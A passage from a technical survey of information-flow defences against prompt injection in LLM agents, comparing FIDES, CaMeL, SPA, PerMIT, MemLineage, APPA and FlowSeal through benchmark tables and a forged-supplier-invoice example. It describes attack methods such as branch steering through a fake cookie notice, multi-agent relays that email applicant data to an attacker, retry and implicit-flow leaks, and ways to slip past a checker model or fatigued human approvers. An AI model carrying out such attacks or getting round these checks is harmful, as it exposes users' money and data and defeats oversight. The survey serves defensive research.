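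FIDES handles control dependence by raising the conversation's label when the planner opens the answer and giving every later call the raised label. The label also records what type of answer the planner saw, so a policy can allow an action after an untrusted yes or no but forbid the same action after untrusted free text. However, if the planner decides not to act, there is no call to label.

The formal guarantee for secrets is *explicit secrecy*. Any sequence of steps the agent can carry out must produce the same public data when applied to two sets of data that differ only in their secrets. Because the definition holds the steps fixed, it does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of steps.

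The next table compares FIDES with two simpler planners on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The last four columns show tasks completed with label checks on and no attack.

| Planner | Attacks that succeeded without checks | With checks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 152 | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Has variables but can't open them | 0 | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
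| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Complete isolation stopped every attack without any label checks. FIDES needed the checks because its planner could open a variable containing an attacker's instructions and follow them. The tests left out the restricted answer types, so they don't show how well yes-or-no questions work in practice.

### A program written in advance

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planner writes a whole program before the agent reads anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the process. The planner turns the user's request into restricted Python code. An interpreter runs the code, calls the tools, sends untrusted text to a quarantined model and stores that model's answers in variables. Each value has a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these records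 and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as the agent following only paths that the planner created from the user's request and other trusted information. An email can change a variable's value or determine which existing branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.

An attacker can succeed just by influencing which branch of a program an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs for these agents usually include a branch for dismissing cookie notices. A fake notice inside an advertisement made the agent take that branch and click through to the attacker's website.

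The guarantee also depends on the program the planner writes. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL, without its policies, on a banking task that asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner wrote a loop, with a case for each tool, that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file could then use any of those tools without changing the program.

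CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks control dependence. *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that this mode deals with the conditional requests and error-based leaks that CaMeL's designers had identified. But Garby and colleagues found that strict mode raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it has the same leak as Fenton's two-branch program. An agent could therefore send an email that reveals whether an account balance is above a threshold. They also found that untrusted text became trusted when a program inserted it into a longer string.

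Secrets can also leak outside the interpreter, because when a program fails, an ordinary loop that CaMeL doesn't track tries again. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so enough retries can reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that untrusted text can leave the interpreter and come back as a request that a planner follows. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One looked up job applicants in a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary of the result into a message to the third agent, whose job was to send notifications. That agent's planner treated the message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. An agent's memory creates the same weakness if a later session loads old notes as part of its instructions.

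The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends such values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

### SPA's stored results

SPA, from August 2026, applies this separation to memory. It calls the planner once for each user request, and the planner returns a complete plan. A plan can contain six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. SPA checks the labels of the whole plan before running any of it. If the check fails, SPA stops and doesn't give the planner a reason, so nobody can use repeated rejections to work out a plan that passes.

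After a successful run, SPA saves the result of each tool call and each answer from the quarantined model in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the value's format, what it represents, its purpose in the plan and which request produced it. Later planners see only the descriptions. The original planner writes them before the tools run, so they can't contain anything from an email that the agent reads during the plan.

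To check a plan, SPA keeps a label for its current position, pc, which starts as the label of the user's request. For a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, it computes

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

Here ⊔ stands for SPA's combination rule, which raises secrecy and lowers trust.

| Step | How SPA sets the label | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a stored value | saved label ⊔ pc | nothing yet |
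| Ask the quarantined model | λ(s) | nothing yet |
| Call a tool | λ(s) ⊔ the fixed label of that tool's output | λ(s) must meet the tool's limits on secrecy and trust |
| Show something to the user | no new value | if λ(s) breaks the display limits, SPA blanks out the item |
| Branch on a condition p | pc becomes pc ⊔ λ(p) inside both branches | every step in both branches |
| Loop over a list v | pc becomes pc ⊔ λ(v) inside the loop, and each item gets this label | every step in the loop |

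Fenton's two-branch program can't be written as a SPA plan because it assigns a variable inside one branch and reads it afterwards, and SPA discards any variable created inside a branch when the branch ends. SPA also avoids CaMeL's problem with retries, because the result of the check depends only on the plan and the labels, not on the stored text.

SPA handles the Acme example well if the company stores the two accounts separately. In March, a plan reads the email and uses the quarantined model to extract the account number. SPA saves the number ending in 9082 with an untrusted label and a description such as "bank account given in Acme's email". The contract account is a separate, trusted entry. In April, the planner reads both descriptions and retrieves the contract account, and the payment goes through. If it retrieves the account from the email instead, SPA rejects the plan before any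 money moves. The original problem returns only if a plan uses the quarantined model to merge the two entries.

SPA also catches cases where untrusted text influences an action without being copied into it. Suppose the user says, "Pay Acme's contract account unless the email mentions new bank details." The plan has to branch on an untrusted answer, so pc is untrusted inside both branches, and SPA blocks the payment even though the account number is trusted. Blocking it is correct if any influence counts, because the email can determine whether Acme gets paid. But the user asked for this precaution, and the email can at most delay a legitimate payment.

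The planner doesn't see the stored labels either, and has only one attempt. If an earlier planner described the email's account as "Acme's current bank account", a later planner could easily choose it, and the payment would fail even though a trusted account was available. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* tests Prudentia, a version of FIDES that does take labels into account when it plans. Compared with an agent without label tracking, Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer human approvals, while FIDES and a simpler label-tracking agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer.

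One implicit flow through SPA's memory remains. SPA saves results only if the plan runs to the end, and a plan stops if a field it needs is missing. An email without that field could therefore prevent SPA from saving anything. The next planner would then see one description fewer, and there would be no label on the missing entry to show that the email had affected memory.

### The test with several requests

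AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't test memory. SPA's developers therefore built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. They identified by hand which results each task needs and split the task where a later step uses an earlier result. GPT-5.4 worded the requests, which the developers reviewed. The developers planted the attacks at the start of each task and scored the outcome after the last request. GPT-5.4 nano served as both the planner and the quarantined model.

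| Set-up | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

Hiding the stored values from the planner reduced the share of completed tasks by only 3.4 percentage points, and the planner still found the right entry in 95.4% of the cases where one existed. In about 17% of cases, the earlier request had stored nothing to reuse. If those cases count as failures, the reuse rate was 80.1% without checks and 73.4% with them.

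The label checks reduced task completion much more, by 27.2 percentage points. They stopped about 45% of runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. They had few attacks left to prevent. Of the 949 attack runs per set-up, about three succeeded without the checks (0.3%) and about two with them (0.2%). In two runs with checks on, AgentDojo recorded a successful attack even though SPA had rejected the plan, so the checks may have stopped every real attack, but that would still be only about three runs.

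Label checks are still useful, but they have little left to stop in AgentDojo because most of its attacks are of a kind that isolation already prevents. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance is enough. In the other 47, the plan may already contain the call the attacker needs, such as a payment, so the attacker only has to change its details. The forged Acme account is an attack of this kind. On the original single-request tasks, SPA without checks let four attacks through, all on one banking task, and the checks stopped all four.

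The low attack rates are also weak evidence of protection against delayed attacks. *SPA* acknowledges that AgentDojo's attack mainly targets fresh tool results and hardly tests delayed poisoning of memory. Even when the planner could read the stored values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, so hiding those values could not have prevented many more. The test also doesn't include an ordinary agent that plans as it reads, so it can't separate the effect of early planning from the model's own resistance. Some recent models ignore these attacks even without protection. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949, while GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1%.

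The better argument for SPA's isolation is that a planner can't follow an instruction it never receives. To measure the benefit, researchers would need an attack adapted to memory, such as Trojan Hippo.

### How much a limited answer can carry

Designs that let the planner learn something about hidden text usually limit the form of the answer. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A quarantined model reads each report and may answer only yes, no or unclear, and the system treats anything else as unclear. An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can change only which of the three words the agent receives.

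An answer with m options carries at most log₂(m) bits, because b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities. If the agent stores k such answers, together they carry at most

k × log₂(m) bits.

| Permitted answers | Options | Bits per answer | Bits in 30 daily answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 | 48 |
| One of eight suppliers | 8 | 3 | 90 |
| Last four digits of an account | 10,000 | 13.3 | 399 |

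One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 30 bits in a month, enough to distinguish about a billion possibilities. Identifying an eight-digit account number takes only 27 bits. A planner could recover the number without reading the email by asking whether it is above 50 million, then halving the remaining range with each question.

An attacker can't do this alone, because the agent has to ask suitable questions and then combine the answers. The calculation gives only an upper limit, but it shows that limiting each answer doesn't limit what a memory accumulates. In FIDES, combining yes-or-no answers gives a label that still has the type "yes or no", whether there are two answers or 30. A policy that accepts the label for 30 answers as one bit of outside influence would be wrong by a factor of 30. A memory system would have to add up the bits over all sessions instead of joining the types.

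Branches in a plan can also carry information from outside text. Foerster and colleagues counted an average of 3.7 conditional branches in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo and 39.7 in their own programs for operating a computer. With 40 two-way branches and no loops, the number of routes that outside text can choose between ranges from 41 (about 5.4 bits) if the branches are all nested to 2⁴⁰ (40 bits) if they follow one after another.

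The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since one bit is enough to decide whether the company pays Acme early. A restricted type can keep instructions out and still let a wrong value in. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows whole numbers to reach the planner because a number can't express a command. That protects the planner from a takeover, but a wrong number such as 9082 can still get through. Unless its size is limited, a whole number can also carry any number of bits.

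### When the next step depends on the text

Isolation works best when the planner can write down the steps in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls a task *data-dependent* if no single sequence of tool calls and final response works whatever the data contains. By its count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, which comes to 20 of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

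A program with branches can handle many of these, such as adding a meeting only if an email asks for one. It can't handle "do whatever is on my to-do list" unless the planner foresees every item. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. It introduced 60 new tasks that all do, averaging 7.1 steps. In these tasks, the agent also has to follow harmless instructions from outside, such as a message on a checkout page asking it to log in first. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of them. SPA's completion rate of 62.5% comes from a benchmark built on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, so it would probably be lower on tasks like these.

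Two tests from November 2026 also found low completion rates. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate on a set of new cases (2.5%) but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. For a company worried about forged invoices, this comparison may overstate PromptArmor's protection, because a sentence that only states a new account number contains no instruction to remove.

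*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gave CaMeL a separate trust label for each field of a tool's result and required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. With these changes, CaMeL completed about 13% of tasks, with or without an attack. The SPA paper proposes field-level labels as a way to recover lost tasks, but CaMeL's result suggests that finer labels alone may not recover many, at least when the system also has to plan in advance.

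Isolation reduces task completion less when the planner is better. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the effect of planning ahead. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to a program before seeing the data. In some, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program that had requested the data continued anyway, though a planner that read the reply could have caught the mismatch.

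Better planners don't seem to reduce the failures caused by label checks in the same way. When Garby and colleagues turned on CaMeL's policies for the banking tasks, successful runs fell from 32 to 18 out of 48 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. If the user asks the agent to make a payment described in an untrusted file, every correct plan has to take the payment details from that file, even though a better planner can foresee more branches.

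Long tasks with uncertain steps are harder still. Foerster and colleagues wrote programs that checked the screen before each action and included fallbacks for what might appear. The best agent using this approach kept 57% of the performance of ordinary agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning first suits software engineering poorly because programmers must keep checking results and revising their approach.

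An agent could instead read the text and give up some of its abilities. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) suggests an "untrusted mode" for web agents, which lets the planner see hidden text but blocks certain actions, such as leaving the page. The defence against Trojan Hippo that keeps a label with each entry follows the same principle.

In the Acme example, isolation protects the company from a forged email but can also hide a genuine one. If Acme has changed banks, a planner that sees only descriptions may keep paying the old account, with nobody aware of a reason to phone Acme. A plan can reduce this risk by having the quarantined model check whether any stored email mentions new bank details, then showing the user the answer without making any payment depend on it. The user can then phone Acme. But even if Acme confirms the change, the account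 number ending in 9082 keeps its untrusted label, and the agent can't pay that account until someone removes the label.

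## Removing a label after a check

If someone phones Acme and learns that the account ending in 9082 is genuine, the company needs a way to remove the untrusted label from the account number. Security researchers call this deliberate removal *endorsement*, and they call the removal of a secrecy label *declassification*. These are the standard remedies for label creep, because a join can't lower a label.

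Any such step deliberately breaks noninterference, because a payment to 9082 after the phone call still depends on the email. The system can at most guarantee that untrusted data affects sensitive actions only through the approved step. In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers added a condition called *robust declassification*, which requires that an attacker not control what the system releases. For endorsement, the attacker must not control what the system approves.

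Suppose the company lets its agent tell a supplier the terms of that supplier's own contract. If the agent picks the contract by the name at the bottom of an email, anyone who signs as Acme can read Acme's terms. The phone call has the same weakness if the finance team dials the number printed in the email, because the forger may answer.

### PerMIT's confirmation step

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a memory system in which untrusted memory can reach the planner only through endorsement. Only text that the user typed and exact values that the user confirmed count as trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including all tool results and any text the user pastes.

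The planner sees an untrusted entry only as an opaque handle, which works like a hidden variable in FIDES. A quarantined reading model searches the untrusted entries and can summarise them, but its summaries stay untrusted. When the planner passes a handle to a tool, PerMIT does the following:

1. It looks up the text behind the handle.
2. It shows the user the exact text, where the text came from, the tool, and the user's original request.
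3. If the user rejects the text, the tool doesn't run.
4. If the user accepts, the tool runs with exactly that text. PerMIT saves a confirmed copy for use with that tool and leaves the untrusted original as it was.

The planner can also write out a value itself. Such a value can go to a sensitive tool without the user being asked only if it matches, character for character, something the user typed or confirmed for that tool.

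In one example from the paper, a web page about a dentist contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The planner requests the contact details, gets a handle and puts it in the email. If the reading model has picked out the planted instruction, the user sees it on the screen in place of the phone number.

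A search that finds nothing returns the same kind of handle as a successful one. This prevents the implicit flow that remains in SPA, where a missing entry changes the next planner's input.

### The two theorems

*Action Integrity* guarantees that every argument of a sensitive tool is either a value the user typed or a value that this user approved, character for character, for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker, the planner and the reading model do. It assumes that PerMIT labels data correctly by source, that stored entries never change, and that the screen shows the true text. It also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. The guarantee depends most on this last assumption, which fails whenever somebody clicks "accept" without reading.

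*Reasoning Integrity* covers the planner's behaviour. It compares two runs that start from the same state, with the same typed input, timing of steps and random choices, but with different untrusted text in memory. If D is everything PerMIT displayed, together with the user's decisions, and B is everything the planner did, then

D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⟹ B(run 1) = B(run 2).

Hidden text therefore affects the planner only through the screen. This is noninterference with one stated exception, and it holds even when the user's decisions are wrong. An attacker can still influence those decisions by changing what appears on the screen. The theorem also doesn't cover what someone could learn from how long a run takes or whether it finishes.

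Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, for a single user and runs of any length. The proofs cover a model of PerMIT, and a real program can differ from its model. They found such a difference in another defence, the one in Trojan Hippo's test suite that keeps a label with each memory entry. Its email search marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing email read a different record. With the language model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded on Mem0 and two of 20 on a memory list that the agent maintains, although the defence's rules should make this impossible.

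### Results on Trojan Hippo

The next table compares PerMIT with that defence. Each cell gives average utility, then the attack success rate.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable store, no defence | 86%, 0% | 73%, 10% | 68%, 80% | 99%, 20% |
| Searchable store, label kept with each entry | 47%, 0% | 53%, 0% | 48%, 0% | 67%, 0% |
| PerMIT, every request accepted | 97%, 0% | 93%, 10% | 91%, 10% | 89%, 0% |
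| PerMIT, simulated user who is always right | 97%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 91%, 0% | 89%, 0% |
| PerMIT, agent's own model confirms | 93%, 0% | 88%, 0% | 91%, 0% | 83%, 0% |

PerMIT kept far more utility than the defence that blocks outgoing email for the rest of a session. Some of the difference comes from its reading model, which searches memory better than the ordinary store does. That is probably why PerMIT had higher utility than even the undefended store with three of the four models.

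The security figures are weak evidence about the confirmation step. When PerMIT accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so a careful user or model had few attacks left to stop. Jiang and colleagues didn't adapt the attack emails to the confirming models, and they leave this as an open question. The theorems are better evidence for PerMIT than the zeros in the table, but they don't cover the quality of the confirmation decisions.

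### An approved value in the wrong place

A confirmation in PerMIT covers an exact value and a tool, but not the argument's position, the task, the purpose, the time or the call's other arguments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which allows payments that nobody would have approved.

Suppose the finance team phones Acme and then confirms the account ending in 9082 for the payment tool. In June, the agent confuses two suppliers and sends another supplier's money to 9082. PerMIT doesn't prompt for confirmation, because the team has already confirmed that value for that tool. It also doesn't prompt if Acme has since closed the account. And if the team once confirmed the amount 40,000 for a rent payment, the agent can pay 40,000 to 9082 without a new confirmation, even if Acme's invoice was for 200.

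If a confirmation records a value but not the field it was confirmed for, an attacker could exploit the omission. The attacker might email the company and ask it to quote a long reference number with its next payment. The number looks harmless, so the user confirms it as a reference, but it is also the attacker's bank account number. If the planner later puts it in the account field, it matches a confirmed value.

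All of these payments satisfy Action Integrity. Reasoning Integrity prevents hidden text from steering the planner into making them, but the planner can still make its own mistakes. A longer passage that the user has approved for reading may also contain instructions.

Narrower approvals prevent this kind of reuse. According to Jiang and colleagues, TMA-NM requires a new approval for each specific action. *Agent libOS* similarly limits a person's approval to release a secret. The approval covers one agent, one recipient, one payload and particular versions of the source data, and it is valid for only one delivery. It doesn't change the labels on the data and can't make untrusted data trusted.

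Single-use approvals require more confirmations. If a company pays eight suppliers monthly and received all their account numbers by email, PerMIT needs eight confirmations, while a system with single-use approvals needs 96 a year.

### Checking where each argument came from

Some payments need no endorsement because the sensitive value comes from a trusted source and the untrusted text is only present in the same context window. *MemLineage* adds rules that specify which sources may supply each sensitive argument. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a payment. An outside to-do list may not, but it can stay in the context window.

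If an argument comes from the wrong source, MemLineage can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also *repair* the call by replacing the bad value with one from an authorised source. The table shows four scripted bill payments.

| What the agent had | One label for the whole context | Rules for each argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted bill and an untrusted note | blocked | allowed |
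| Trusted bill, recipient planted by an attacker | blocked | repaired |
| Trusted bill, recipient and amount planted | blocked | repaired |
| Untrusted evidence only | blocked | blocked |

Across 13 such actions, which also included emails, file access and web requests, the argument rules recovered nine and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. The other four probably had no trusted value to use, in which case blocking them was correct. A single label for the whole context recovered none of the 13.

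A live test with GPT-5.3-Codex covered six combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking set. With no defence, the agent completed two tasks and one attack succeeded. With repair, it completed five tasks and no attack succeeded. When the developers made the agent more susceptible to attack, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with repair.

In these live tests, MemLineage took its trusted bill details from the benchmark's answer key. A real company would need a supplier database or accounting system that it trusts as much. The results therefore show what repair can do when the right value is available, but not how often a company would have that value.

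Repair can also be wrong. If Acme really has changed banks, MemLineage may replace the new account, 9082, with the old one, 4417, and send the money there, leaving only an audit record of the change. Rules about arguments also don't cover the decision to act. If an email persuades the agent to pay the contract account two weeks early, the recipient and amount stay the same, so rules that check them won't catch it.

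### Recovering after the label has collapsed

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conservative rule of one label for the whole conversation and focuses on what an agent can do after a check fails, when reading more trusted data can't help.

APPA, their system, therefore tells the agent which registered ways out exist:

- **A ruling.** A person, a fixed rule or another model approves one exact call. The ruling doesn't change any label and can't be reused.
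- **A cleaned copy.** A registered program replaces the data with a safer version, for instance by deleting personal details.
- **A label for unlabelled data.** If a tool returned data with no label, a registered check can assign one, up to a fixed limit.
- **A child branch.** A copy of the agent reads the untrusted text and returns only a short, structured answer. APPA then discards the copy's transcript, and the main conversation keeps its label.

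A call may also fail because an earlier step is missing, such as a manager's sign-off, in which case the agent can complete that step first. APPA bases each check on the label the conversation would have after the call. This catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, which a check on the current label would miss.

The division between rulings and cleaned copies follows the idea behind robust declassification. Even if an attacker fully controls the planner, it can't forge a ruling, change the approved call or expand what an authority may approve. It can still try to persuade an authority to approve something within that authority's power.

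As with other restricted answers, APPA checks the format of what a child branch returns but not whether it is true. If the company trusted any correctly formatted account number from a child branch, the number ending in 9082 would lose its label without a phone call to verify it.

In Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios, APPA completed 88–90% of runs with three models, and no attack succeeded in 600 opportunities. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 35% without the list of ways out and to 56.5% without child branches, so these recovery steps preserved useful work. The basic checks were still enough to block these attacks, as none succeeded in either case.

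On AgentThreatBench, which includes attacks on memory, APPA again let no attack through and completed 64–77% of runs. It did worst on the memory tasks, completing 71 of 150 with ordinary prompts. A simple configuration of FIDES completed all 150, but its policy didn't check what passed from memory to the user. When the prompts encouraged models to follow instructions found in data, that configuration let 103 of 150 memory attacks succeed.

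### Letting a model approve what leaves

A model can also decide when to remove a secrecy label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which intercepts every outgoing message and every write to a shared document. If the agent has read protected records and the owner hasn't approved the recipient, a separate model compares those records with the proposed text and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can influence it only through the proposed text.

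The proof shows that information derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly answers SAFE, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the checker makes that mistake.

One of the attacks tested against FlowSeal uses an implicit flow. The attacker lists true and false statements about somebody's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the remaining statements reveal the diagnosis. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when a prompt told the agent to get consent before sharing, compared with 2.3% under FlowSeal. Across all eight kinds of attack tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items, and it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

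Shim and colleagues then replaced the checker with a fixed answer. The leak rates are for an attack that invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.

| Checker | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When labels could not be removed, the agent completed no tasks, because FlowSeal treated every recipient as unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for consent. This is the extreme case of label creep. Adding a single yes-or-no decision by a model recovered most of the lost utility.

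The checker isn't always right. Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main weakness and suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look harmless. The agent also shared too little under FlowSeal. In runs where the owner would have agreed, it shared 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61–86% under four other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often.

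### How carefully people read

PerMIT's guarantee depends on careful confirmation, and confirmation requests are frequent. In tests of three models with different verifiers, 120 harmless checks per configuration triggered between 98 and 125 requests, or about one per check. The checks were designed to exercise memory, so everyday use may trigger fewer requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured what people do with such requests. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

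Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

At four rules per person, the 140 rules imply 35 people, who faced 245 excessive actions in total. About 60% of those actions ran, compared with about 40% in the group that approved every action individually. Fatigue can't fully explain the difference, since the group with fewer prompts approved more. The excessive actions were the agent's own, not an outsider's forgeries, so the rates may not apply to a bank account with "from an email" displayed beside it. Still, they are far from PerMIT's assumption that every acceptance is sound.

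In everyday use, many people stop reading approval prompts or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and prompts that didn't show what a command would do in 31. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites evidence that experienced users interrupt agents more often, even though they approve more actions automatically. Interrupting helps during long tasks but not with actions that finish in a second, such as a payment.

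*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so asking about more actions can make a system less safe. This is a good reason to keep labels precise, because every overtainted value that reaches a sensitive tool uses up some of that attention.

Even an attentive reader may lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that those facts may not be in the action itself. PerMIT can show the account number ending in 9082 and correctly state that it came from an email, but it can't show who owns the account.

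PerMIT also has a shared mode, in which once enough users (ten in the tests) have confirmed an entry for a tool, others can use it without being asked. In a simulation of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals each person had to give by 38%. If honest reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries, the chance that one gets through is at most 0.9% per attempt, though the risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Ten approvals may also be less reliable than they appear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners use agents, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver instead of trust.

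### When a model confirms

A model could take over the confirmations to avoid human fatigue. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on the four models in the table above, the agent's own model rejected 9–14% of harmless requests, and two small Qwen models rejected 8–32%. The worst combination reduced Kimi K2.5's utility from 91% to 71%. The larger Qwen model was not consistently better than the smaller one.

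Wrong acceptances matter more, and the tests barely measured them. An attacker who can send many emails can keep trying new wordings. If each wording independently had a 1% chance of fooling the model, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 succeeded. Under PerMIT's rules, the approved value would then stay approved for that tool.

A model that sees only the text also can't phone Acme to check the number. The model can sensibly reject values that are obviously wrong, such as an instruction in place of a phone number, and pass the rest to a person. PerMIT allows this combination.

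### Deciding the Acme payment

Suppose the finance team typed the contract notes, the email is a separate entry, and a user asks the agent to pay Acme's latest invoice.

| System | Agent proposes 4417 | Agent proposes 9082 | After Acme confirms 9082 by phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerMIT | pays, because a user typed the number | shows the number and its source, and pays only if the user accepts | one acceptance covers later payments too |
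| MemLineage with argument rules | pays | replaces it with 4417 or blocks the payment | the user names the account in a new request |
| APPA | pays if the main conversation hasn't taken in the email; otherwise needs a ruling | needs a ruling on this exact payment | needs a ruling for each payment |
| FlowSeal | pays | pays, because the number isn't one of the company's secrets | no change |

FlowSeal doesn't suit this payment because it protects secrets and doesn't check who caused an action. The other three stop an unapproved payment to 9082 and can pay the contract account as long as the email stays separate from the notes. If only the merged entry remained, MemLineage would have no authorised number, and the other two would need someone's approval even for a payment to 4417.

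They differ more on the email that only asks for early payment. PerMIT hides the request from the planner, so the request has no effect unless the user approves showing it. APPA would require a ruling if the main conversation had read the email. MemLineage's argument rules would let the payment through because the account and amount are correct.

If Acme really has changed its account, the finance team can confirm this by phoning Acme on a number from the contract, then type the new account number into memory as a new entry. The agent can then use that entry with a trusted label, while the email stays labelled untrusted. PerMIT distinguishes typed text from pasted text, so a number pasted from the email would still need confirmation. But no tracker can detect whether the person who typed the number made the phone call or copied it from the email by hand.
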